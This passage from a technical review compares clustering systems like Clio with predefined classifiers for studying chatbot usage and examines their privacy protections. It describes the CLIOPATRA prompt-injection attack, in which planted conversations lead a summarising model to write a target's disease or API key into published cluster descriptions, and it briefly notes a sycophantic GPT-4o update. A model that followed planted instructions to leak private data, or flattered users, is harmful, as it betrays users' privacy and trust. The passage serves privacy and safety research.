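Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters, and a small cluster may hold several unrelated activities. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to publish. If a cluster about tax returns held 1% of conversations in March and 2% in April, the cluster's boundary might have changed while people's use of Claude stayed the same. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what those categories contain.

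Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. A person might ask for a recipe and then, in the same chat, about chest pain. The reviewers in 2024 found that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the requests, and that the model usually kept the more harmful ones. The omissions therefore skew the results toward harmful requests, as the names do.

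The published accuracy figures, including the 3% of misplaced conversations, come from questions about topics. Anthropic warns against citing them for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, which the 2024 paper didn't test. The paper did test one kind of judgment, the model's 1-to-5 rating of how concerning a conversation was. Across the 200 reviewed conversations, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reviewers' ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Judging whether a chat is dangerous is probably easier than judging whether a person is absorbed or frustrated, which is the sort of question the Oxford group asked. The reliability of the group's results on feelings therefore depends on whatever checks it made itself.

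### What other methods change

Several other systems look for unexpected patterns in text, and some of them avoid weaknesses of Clio. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a tool that produces written tests instead of clusters. LLooM condenses texts into short bullet points, groups these, and asks a model for patterns that some of the points in a group share. The model writes each pattern as a name and a question, such as whether a comment challenges traditional gender roles. LLooM then applies every question to every text.

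In LLooM, a text can match several concepts or none, so conversations with more than one topic aren't a problem. LLooM also runs again on the texts that matched nothing. Anyone can read the question that defines a concept and check it against examples, which isn't possible with Clio's clusters because their borders are distances between lists of numbers. Lam and colleagues report that in their test cases the concepts covered 93% of texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic, a widely used clustering tool. Results still vary from run to run.

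LLooM's drawback is cost. An average run cost $1.44 for at most 200 texts, or at least 0.7 cents per text, compared with an estimate of about 0.05 cents per conversation for Clio. The two used different models, so the comparison is rough. Most of LLooM's cost came from checking every text against every concept, which would take a billion judgments for a thousand concepts and a million conversations.

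Clio's design has been easy to copy. Kura, an open-source library, applies a similar process to any company's chat logs, and its developers report analysing 6,000 conversations in under seven minutes for about $2. Phylliida (2025), in *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, released a version that runs on the user's own computers, so an organisation can study its logs without sending them to an AI company. Phylliida ran it on about 400,000 conversations with a small open model, Qwen 3 8B. The published demonstration uses public data, so readers can open the conversations in a cluster and check whether its name fits.

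Other researchers have changed how the software decides on the groups:

- *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) begins with k-means, then has a model look at pairs of similar clusters and decide whether to merge them. Nobody has to fix the final number of clusters in advance. The method leaves only the merging to a model, because models that invent their own labels produce different ones when the same data arrive in a different order.
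- *Urania* (2025), the paper on Google's system with a mathematical privacy limit, groups about 4,000 low-level summaries into some 70 themes. Like Clio, it uses a model to name them, but it assigns each summary to the nearest theme by distance, where Clio asks Claude to choose.
- *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) removes near-identical WildChat conversations before a model derives two levels of topics from the summaries. That helps in a collection as full of templates as WildChat. It would be a mistake in a search for spam networks, where repetition is often what gives the accounts away.

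The newest methods analyse the actions of AI agents. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises and embeds an agent's actions, then looks for behaviour that is distinctive of one group of transcripts compared with another, without anyone having to write a rule first. This kind of comparison might have suited the GPT-4o update, but it is not yet clear whether it works as well on ordinary chat, where the "action" is a tone of voice.

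*Insights Generator* (2026) uses AI agents to explore records of other agents' work. They typically read 50 to 200 records, propose hypotheses and test them on small samples. They also have instructions for finding omissions, such as a skipped safety check. Because they can't search for a missing step directly, they work out what a record would contain if the step had been done, search for that, and compare the records that have it with those that don't. Clustering summaries would usually miss these omissions, because a summary seldom mentions what didn't happen.

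## Predefined classifiers, and how they compare with clustering

With a predefined classifier, researchers write the categories before they see any data, and a model then assigns each message or conversation to one of them. Because the definitions stay the same, a company can track how common a use is over time. Clusters are unreliable for this because their boundaries change with every run.

### OpenAI's five classifiers

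Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT is a good example of the method because they published most of their prompts. Privacy Filter, an internal language model, first removes identifying details from each sampled message. The researchers report that the filter agrees substantially with human judgement, but they give no figures. Other models then label the message, and the researchers see only the labels.

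A single message often makes little sense by itself. In an example the researchers invented, a user writes "10 more" after asking for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. The classifiers therefore also read up to ten earlier messages. They read at most 5,000 characters of each, because longer inputs could make the labels less consistent.

Every sampled message goes through five classifiers:

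- The first decides whether the message is probably part of paid work.
- The second decides whether the user is asking for information or advice, wants the chatbot to produce something, or is only expressing a thought or feeling.
- The third picks one of 24 topics, which the researchers group under seven headings.
- The fourth picks one of 332 work activities from the O*NET database, or "unclear", for a total of 333 labels.
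- The fifth estimates from the user's next messages whether the user was satisfied.

GPT-5 mini does the first four jobs and GPT-5 does the last.

The wording of the categories has a large effect on the totals. The topic prompt includes sample messages to guide the model. It puts "Im feeling worried" under relationships and personal reflection, a request for tips on reducing stress under health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role play. The study's figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection therefore leaves out some messages that many readers would call emotional. The prompt is public, so readers can check these choices and disagree with them.

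Fixed lists can also force the model to pick a category that may not fit. The prompt for work activities tells the model to choose one of the 332 activities unless the message is unclear or ambiguous. One of its examples assigns the message "french revolution causes" to a work activity, although the sender could easily be a student doing homework.

For about 130,000 users, the researchers also compared these labels with occupation and education. A vendor held the employment data in a data clean room, a system that lets two parties run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. Six of the co-authors and then the vendor had to approve each calculation, and the vendor accepted only results for groups of at least 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would be left out of the results or merged into a larger group such as medical professionals.

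The paper states this minimum only for the employment data. It removed seven occupational groups, including farming and construction, from the main ranking of work activities. Some charts in the appendix show the suppressed groups as zero, so a zero there can represent as many as 99 people.

### How often the labels match human judgement

OpenAI's researchers tested the classifiers on 149 WildChat messages (100 for work activities), after using a separate set of 46 to choose prompts and models. The table gives their results as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

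| Classifier | Two people compared | Model compared with the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic, seven headings | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Work activity, 333 labels | 0.37 | Not calculated |

The fifth classifier, for satisfaction, did little better than chance.

The two columns aren't directly comparable, so the model's higher scores in the first three rows don't show that it outperforms people. The most common answer among three people is more stable than any one person's answer, so it is easier to agree with. Agreement among the three annotators rose when the model was added as a fourth, from 0.66 to 0.68 for paid work, from 0.60 to 0.63 for the choice between asking, doing and expressing, and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic. The model was therefore about as consistent with the annotators as they were with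 one another.

The model and the annotators also worked from different material. The model read the earlier messages, while the annotators got a one-sentence summary of them that another model had written.

The annotators often disagreed about work activities, partly because many of the categories overlap. If a user wanted a short story, one annotator might choose "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and the other "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes". The appendix gives inconsistent figures for the agreement between the two annotators, 0.37 in its table and 0.27 in its text.

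The model chose the self-expression heading, which includes relationships, less often than the annotators did, and practical guidance more often. This suggests that the 1.9% figure may be somewhat too low. But if messages about relationships were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, the 149 test messages would include about three of them, too few to tell whether the classifier catches half of such messages or nearly all of them.

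### What errors do to rare categories

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no classifier. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other cases that it does not flag.

Suppose that a chatbot supports a user's delusion in 0.1% of conversations, and that a classifier for this has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a sample of one million conversations, the results would be:

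| | Delusion supported | Delusion not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.09% of conversations, almost eleven times the true share, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. Most are false because there are 999 ordinary conversations for every one it should flag.

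Better sensitivity would hardly help, because only 9% of flags would be correct even if the classifier caught every true case. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would help much more. The classifier would flag 0.19% of conversations, and 47% of those flags would be correct.

For common categories, the same classifier underestimates the share. If the true share were 20%, it would report 18.8%, because it would miss more cases than it falsely flagged. The errors cancel out at a true share of about 9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) plots this bias for several error rates and finds the same pattern, with overestimates when the content is rare and underestimates when it is common.

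False alarms also hide changes. If the chatbot began to support delusions twice as often, in 0.2% of conversations, the share of flagged conversations would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, an increase of about 8%.

### The correction and what it needs

There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the share of cases that a classifier flags, $p$:

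$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true share, $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ is the specificity. The first term is the true cases that the classifier catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true share gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which gives the correct 0.1%.

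The formula works here because the example gives both error rates, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set (examples that people have labelled) and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

For rare categories, small mistakes in these estimates cause large errors in the result. If the researchers thought the specificity was 99.1% when it was really 99%, the formula would give 0.21%, twice the true share. If they thought it was 98.9%, the formula would give a negative share. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, they would need to label about 38,000 conversations that don't belong in the category.

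Measuring sensitivity takes even more reading if the sample is random. If the true share is 0.1%, researchers would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 100 true cases. They can read fewer by sampling risky-looking conversations more often, as long as they know each conversation's chance of being chosen and weight it accordingly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends this kind of design and warns against estimating error rates on whatever examples are at hand, because models may make more mistakes on risky content.

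Small calibration sets can also make a classifier look perfect. One that catches all three true cases has an estimated sensitivity of 100%, but it could easily miss a third of cases in general. To account for this, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) carries the uncertainty in both error rates through to the final figure. It recommends the correction only when the calibration data are representative of the conversations under study and numerous enough to estimate both rates.

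Those conditions are hard to meet for a company that promises not to read its users' messages. OpenAI's researchers read no ChatGPT conversations for their study, so their evidence on errors comes from WildChat. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic found that questions that worked on WildChat sometimes failed on Claude conversations, and the same could happen with ChatGPT.

The uncertainty matters little for a large category such as writing, but much more for games and role play, which the study estimates at 0.4% of messages. If the classifier wrongly put 0.4% of other messages in that category, it could produce the whole figure with no real cases. There is no evidence that this happened, but a test on 149 messages couldn't rule it out.

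The correction is also unstable when a classifier is poor at telling cases apart. Its denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a small denominator can make the confidence interval very wide.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial system in which a model judge checked AI agents that handled transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure studied, and it reported no failures in one set of conversations. The paper argues that the true rate can't be inferred from such a zero without separate human checks. If a judge like this flags one case in ten, the paper estimates that the true share of failures could be from 29% to 56%. It calls these figures only illustrative, partly because it measured the judge's sensitivity on kinds of failure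 rather than on single turns of conversation.

The difference in shares between two samples is easier to correct than the shares themselves. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both samples, the false alarms mostly cancel out, so knowing the exact specificity matters much less. In the delusion example, the flagged share rose by 0.089 percentage points, and dividing this by 0.89 gives the true increase of 0.1 points.

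A company could use this to compare an old version of a chatbot with a new one, as OpenAI needed to do in April 2025. The assumption of equal error rates might fail, however, if the new version wrote in a style that confused the classifier. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* therefore corrects each side of a comparison separately. In three comparisons in the paper, the measured differences were 2.3, 7.0 and 16.7 percentage points. Allowing for an error of five points on each side, only the largest was certain to keep its direction, because the two errors can add up.

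### Clio against Anthropic's safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues compared clusters and classifiers directly in late 2024. Anthropic already ran classifiers to detect conversations that broke its rules. To find where these failed, the researchers ran Clio on 500,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Both systems have probably changed since, but few companies have published anything similar.

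Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one that usually answered Clio's questions, gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favourite books would get a 1 and an explicit threat of violence a 5. Across clusters, the average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

This agreement is fairly strong, but it applies to cluster averages. Errors on individual conversations partly cancel out within a cluster, so the two systems may have agreed much less often on any one conversation.

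The researchers looked for mistakes in the clusters where the two measures differed most. High concern scores with few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing something:

- They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.
- They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.
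- They flagged 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role play with sensitive themes.

Low concern scores combined with many flags suggested false alarms. The classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain personal details and Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to track or target people. They also flagged programming questions related to security and networking, requests for help choosing profile pictures, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, probably because these mention violence.

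The evidence of false alarms is convincing because the cluster names alone make the errors fairly obvious. The missed cases are harder to assess because Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth, so they were comparing one model's judgement with the output of other classifiers. The flag rate of 31% could mean that the classifiers missed most of the harmful role play, or that much of the role play was harmless and the cluster's name made it sound worse.

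The scale also measures something different from violations of Anthropic's rules. Its example for a score of 4 is a conversation involving possible self-harm. A user in distress may need help without having broken any rule, so a classifier that detects violations should not flag them.

The main evidence for the concern score was its correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Anthropic's existing safety tools had flagged half of the conversations in that test, so harmful conversations that the tools missed could appear only in the random half, which probably contained few, if any. The test is therefore weak evidence that the score can find what the classifiers miss. The comparison also couldn't reveal a kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked.

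### Finding something and then counting it

Tamkin and colleagues promoted Clio in 2024 mainly as a way to find unanticipated uses and risks. In 2026, Anthropic advised leaving the counting to fixed categories. Together, these suggest a cycle in which clusters reveal a new pattern, someone defines it, and a classifier counts it. The advice is sensible for fairly common uses of a chatbot, but each method has gaps that the other doesn't always fill.

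A predefined classifier can count only the categories that people have defined for it. OpenAI's sample covers April 2025, and its chart of topics shows a spike that month in the category that includes images, after ChatGPT gained a new image generator. For several days in the same month, many users were talking to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. None of the five classifiers was designed to detect flattery by the assistant, so the charts of topics and purposes couldn't show it directly. The satisfaction classifier might even have recorded higher satisfaction.

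Predefined classifiers can also hide new uses inside existing categories. The topic list includes "other", but according to the prompt, this label "should be pretty rare". That instruction probably keeps the results tidy but pushes unfamiliar requests into the closest existing topic. Researchers would have a better chance of noticing new uses if the instruction were looser and they regularly clustered the messages labeled "other". LLooM already does something similar when it runs again on texts that match none of its concepts.

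Clustering has a different weakness, which is that a run can produce thousands of clusters and an analyst may never open the important one. Comparing clusters with a second measure, as Anthropic did with its safety classifiers, is a practical way to decide where to look, but it draws attention only to clusters where the two measures disagree.

Some patterns can't become classifier categories even after an analyst has found them, because counting them requires comparing accounts. The spam network that Clio uncovered in 2024 stood out only because many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would either miss the network or flag every honest marketer who asked for keywords.

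Very rare harms are difficult for both methods. There may be too few cases to form a cluster, and most of the cases a classifier counts may be false alarms. For these harms, a classifier is more useful for selecting conversations for authorised staff to read than for estimating percentages.

The cycle also takes several rounds, and not every researcher gets them. The outside groups in the 2026 pilot received their clusters and category counts from a single run on Claude conversations, so they could not go back and count anything unexpected they found in the clusters.

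## Protecting privacy by redaction, grouping and automated checks

Anthropic's staff checked every cluster from the 2026 pilot by hand before the outside groups received it, in addition to using the protections built into Clio. Those protections are heuristic, so researchers can test them but can't prove that they always work. Tamkin and colleagues chose heuristic protections because formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to the free text that Clio produces.

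### Four layers and a broad definition

Clio protects users in four ways:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, as well as all proper nouns.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. One person who asks about the same lawsuit 200 times can't form a cluster.
3. The model that names and describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
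4. Another model, the auditor, reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Any of these layers can fail, and Tamkin and colleagues count on the others to catch what one misses. They acknowledge that this won't work if the same detail tends to get past several layers. Such shared failures are plausible because three of the four layers depend on a language model's judgement of what is private. The published prompt for describing clusters contains no instruction about private information, although the paper says the model receives one. Anthropic may use a fuller prompt than it printed.

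The paper defines private information as anything that could identify a person, a small number of people or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. The auditor scores each description from 1 to 5, and Anthropic accepts scores of 3 or more.

| Score | What the text reveals | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request for advice on the user's own CV |
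| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a start-up, with the company's name |
| 3 | A group of several thousand people | An email inviting family to Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Nobody, without a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

### Tests with nobody attacking

In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor at three stages of an analysis of 5,000 Claude conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations, or roughly 500, scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the summary step, about 1.5%, or 75 summaries, scored that low. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

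Summarizing the conversations removed most of the private information, but about 1.5% of the summaries still contained identifying details. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations would produce about 3,750 such summaries, and the later privacy layers would have to catch all of them.

The test found no private information in the cluster descriptions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there may have been few descriptions. The paper doesn't say how many clusters the test produced. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes in its cost estimate, a sample of 5,000 would have produced about 50. Even if 6% of descriptions contained private information, a test of 50 would find none about one time in twenty. The paper's list of runs instead gives a sample of 25,000 for this test, which would have produced about 250 clusters. A test of that size could rule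 out a failure rate above roughly 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean dozens of leaks in a run with several thousand clusters.

The auditor was a layer of protection and was also used to measure how well the layers worked. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples. About half were descriptions from a real run, and the rest were similar descriptions to which they had added invented private details. The auditor classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that it recognises details such as names, addresses and financial information, but not that it recognises combinations of ordinary facts that point to one person.

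In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested for a simpler danger, that a summary copies a user's words. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in about 60% of them. Software then grouped the conversations by topic and published a summary of each group. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they included planted strings from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

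Mehta then added a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter that deletes text in the format of an email address, phone number or similar identifier. No planted strings got through, but this was almost guaranteed because the filter included patterns for the planted strings themselves and the test counted only exact copies.

The minimum size seems to have helped very little. Only two of the original 52 clusters had been free of leaks, so if the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 that met the minimum must have leaked before the filter cleaned them. A group of 25 doesn't protect a user whose email address is in the summary. Mehta's leak rate doesn't apply directly to Clio, because Clio's models write descriptions in their own words.

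Mehta's defences cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The lost clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably a similar share of the conversations. A minimum cluster size can therefore remove many kinds of use while barely changing the totals.

### What a minimum size hides

Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum, but an assumed minimum of 50 conversations can illustrate the effect. The table shows how often a behaviour would appear on average in samples of two sizes.

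| How common the behaviour is | In 250,000 conversations | In 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 10 |

A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample the size of those in the 2026 pilot. Clio would drop a cluster that small, or Anthropic would merge it with others, and the name of the merged cluster might not mention the behaviour. A behaviour this rare can still affect many people. In July 2025, 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT messages was about 250,000 messages a day.

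A larger sample helps less than a reader might conclude from the table. With 500,000 conversations, the behaviour would appear 50 times on average, but nearly half of such samples would contain fewer than 50 cases. Reaching the minimum of 50 in 95% of samples would take about 630,000 conversations. Even then, all the cases would have to land in the same cluster. If k-means split the 100 cases in a million conversations evenly among three clusters, each would have about 33, which is below the minimum.

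The cases must also come from enough different accounts. Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions mainly in people who talk to it every day. A hundred such conversations might come from only 15 people and fall short of a 50-account minimum, however serious the harm.

Anthropic also withholds fixed categories with too few users, but readers can sometimes work out the missing number. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic considers this harmless unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

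Higher minimums make it harder to single anyone out, but they also hide more of the rarer behaviours. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. If the minimum were 200, a behaviour would have to occur in at least 1 of 1,250 conversations to reach it in an average sample of 250,000.

Tamkin and colleagues accept this trade-off, writing that the privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some discussions of public figures or organisations. Anthropic's safety staff avoid part of the problem by running Clio without minimum cluster sizes or the auditor, and only a small number of authorised people can see those results. Anthropic can therefore find small groups of harmful conversations that never appear in its published research, and outsiders have to rely on the company to report them.

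### An outsider who plants conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, a paper due to appear at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied an outsider who tries to defeat these protections to learn a secret about a particular person. The outsider already knows a little about the target and can read the company's published clusters. They also have conversations with the chatbot, designed so that Clio will group them with the target's conversation and mention the secret in the cluster's description. The method relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text that it should only analyse.

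An attacker can undermine a minimum group size by adding their own conversations to a cluster. If a cluster has 50 conversations and the attacker wrote 49 of them, it meets a minimum of 50, but the only other conversation is the target's. Requiring a minimum number of accounts doesn't help if the attacker has enough accounts.

Annamalai and colleagues rebuilt Clio on their own computers from the published prompts and attacked this copy rather than the live system. They ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one synthetic medical chat, which was the target, and repeated this for 100 targets. Each target chat gave a patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, which included one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had the list of 47 diseases.

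Some of these facts could be guessed without Clio, so the researchers gave the same information to a Claude model that couldn't see the clusters. It named the right disease for 22% of patients. They compared this baseline with two versions of the attack, one that searched the published clusters for matching words and one in which a language model read them. When the attacker found nothing useful in the clusters, it guessed. In a third version, the attacker answered only when the word search found a match.

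| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct, by word search | Correct, by language model | Patients for whom the cautious attacker answered | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a model Anthropic didn't design its prompts for. The results for Claude are the most relevant to the real system, although the match isn't exact. Anthropic had withdrawn the version that originally described the clusters, so the researchers used a newer one.

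With Claude, the improvement over guessing is modest. The word search raised accuracy from 22% to 34%. When the researchers gave the guessing model an example for each disease, its accuracy rose to 36%, and the attack, which falls back on the same guesses, reached 44%. The cautious attacker's results are more troubling because, for 17 of the 100 patients, the attacker learned the disease and had good reason to be sure of it, which guessing alone can't provide.

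The attack worked less often in larger samples. In these runs the attacker knew five symptoms, as a relative or close friend might. With Claude, the cautious attacker learned the disease of 26 of 100 patients when Clio analysed 1,000 chats, 8 when it analysed 10,000 and 2 when it analysed 100,000. With only two cases, the true rate for 100,000 chats could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Real studies of Claude use at least 250,000 chats, so their rate would probably be lower still.

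Annamalai and colleagues argue that a system has failed if it exposes even a handful of people. This is the usual standard in privacy research, and it makes sense for medical records, because a patient whose diagnosis leaks is harmed even if everyone else's stays private.

They also tried to extract an API key, which works like a password for software. With Claude, the attack recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. This was easier because the target chats included a request for the key to appear exactly as written. The attack failed in the other 44 cases because the model had left the key out of the summary.

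### Why the auditor missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's auditor out of their main experiments and tested it separately. Across the four families of models, the cautious attacker had extracted a disease from 163 clusters. The auditor scored all of these above 2, so Clio would have published them. It gave 58% the top score of 5. Replacing the auditor with a stronger Claude model made no difference.

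The descriptions of these clusters typically included a patient's age, gender or symptoms along with the disease. The auditor's explanations for its scores were that there were no names or locations, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms were generic. Each point is true, but together the details can be enough for someone who already knows a 47-year-old man with those symptoms to recognize him.

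The auditor's instructions help explain this. They tell it to judge whether the text could identify someone, and in one of their examples a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it names nobody. The auditor can therefore pass very sensitive details as long as they don't seem to identify anyone, although Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, says that Clio leaves out "private or sensitive details".

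The researchers also disguised the attack so that its published descriptions looked like ordinary requests about something else. With Claude, the disguised version exposed 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. About 15% of the descriptions still contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms. A person checking thousands of clusters by hand might not notice the other descriptions.

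A system with fixed categories would be harder to attack in this way, because a model that can only choose a label from a list can't write a secret into a description. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge this for OpenAI's system. They argue that planted accounts could still help a group reach the system's minimum size, but they didn't test this.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic commissioned a privacy test for the 2026 pilot. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters it was about to publish, a description of the threats it wanted to guard against, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The Imperial team had two weeks to identify users or cause any of the harms described, and did neither.

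The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. This is a mild form of the copying that Mehta studied. Anthropic doesn't count it as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to change how Claude writes descriptions and to run the team's linking method on future releases, as well as raising the minimum sizes.

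Anthropic's threat model, the document that lists these threats, names four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- learning something about the members of a small, identifiable group;
- linking an organisation to an activity it hasn't made public.

It assumes a capable attacker who knows how the method works and can use public records, social media and the best AI models. It also largely settles a dispute over whether the medical experiments reveal private information in Clio's sense, since Clio's prompts mention names and addresses but not diseases. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the promise in the 2024 paper was broader. Anthropic's example of the second harm is an attacker who infers that a particular person has a serious medical condition, which is what the experiments measured.

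The threat model also covers conversations planted by an attacker, which Anthropic calls possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Anthropic announces the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be chosen at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated checks and human reviewers.

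It also considers a malicious researcher, whose only real opportunity would be in the design of a study. Anthropic reviews the questions and expects the trial run on WildChat to reveal any designed to extract private details.

### The reply, and what remains open

Annamalai and colleagues reported their attack to Anthropic before the pilot's results came out. The company acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Annamalai and colleagues argue that the pilot made the attack more practical, because an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design and plant conversations to suit it. They say Anthropic's audit didn't consider this combination.

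That criticism is mostly right. Anthropic considered planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, and its defense against each relies on a limit that doesn't apply to the other. Outsiders who plant conversations don't know the research question, but a researcher would, having written it. A trial on WildChat might expose a suspicious question, but it can't expose conversations planted later in Claude. The researcher would still need some idea of the dates the analysis would cover, and it is unclear how much the pilot's partners knew about them in advance.

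The Imperial audit can't settle the matter because the team received finished clusters and had no opportunity to plant anything. Its result is good evidence that people who read the published data can't easily identify users, but two weeks' work by one team doesn't prove that nobody could.

The paper also argues that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on the difficulty of planting many conversations, potentially millions. It cites Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale. But this overlooks the strongest part of Anthropic's argument, which is that the target's conversation must also be in the sample, a condition the experiments always met.

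Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 50 million conversations. Each conversation then has a 1 in 200 chance of selection, and an attacker can't improve those odds by planting more conversations. If the attack would succeed for 2% of the targets in the sample, it would succeed for only 1 in 10,000 targets overall. Anthropic doesn't publish its traffic, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Sampling offers less protection to someone who discusses the same illness in dozens of conversations, because each one could be selected. A study limited to health questions might also include a much larger share of the relevant conversations. An attacker who didn't care whom they exposed could target thousands of people at once, although Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested the attack on many people in one run.

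Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic chose its auditors and wrote the list of threats, which it has updated since the audit. Kairouz works at Google Research and helped develop its rival system, Urania.

Both sides agree that the layers can't guarantee privacy. The experiments show fairly clearly that the auditor doesn't reliably notice when a combination of ordinary facts identifies someone, at least when someone has arranged for those facts to appear. Whether the attack would work against the live system is still unknown, and nobody has publicly shown that it has exposed a real user.

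Anthropic could test these privacy protections without putting users at risk. It could create test accounts with invented secrets, let an independent team plant conversations in live traffic during a real study, and publish how many secrets the team recovered. The test should include a team that knows the study's question in advance, since outside researchers would know it too.

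## Differential privacy for conversation analysis

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn by planting conversations, because it caps the influence of the target's conversation on the results no matter what the others contain. The company sets the strength of the protection by choosing a number called epsilon. A smaller epsilon protects people better but requires more random noise, which hides small groups.

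### The definition in numbers

Suppose a company could run the same analysis on two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Because the analysis includes random noise, each set could produce many different results. The analysis $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets $x$ and $x'$ and every set of possible results $E$:

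$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The rule applies in both directions, since either dataset can be the one with the extra conversation. When delta is zero, one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At an epsilon of 0.04, this factor is about 1.04, so a result with a 10% chance without a person's conversation has a chance between 9.6% and 10.4% with it.

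The definition also limits what an attacker can infer. The last column of the table is for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data.

| Epsilon | Largest change in the probability of a result | How sure the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
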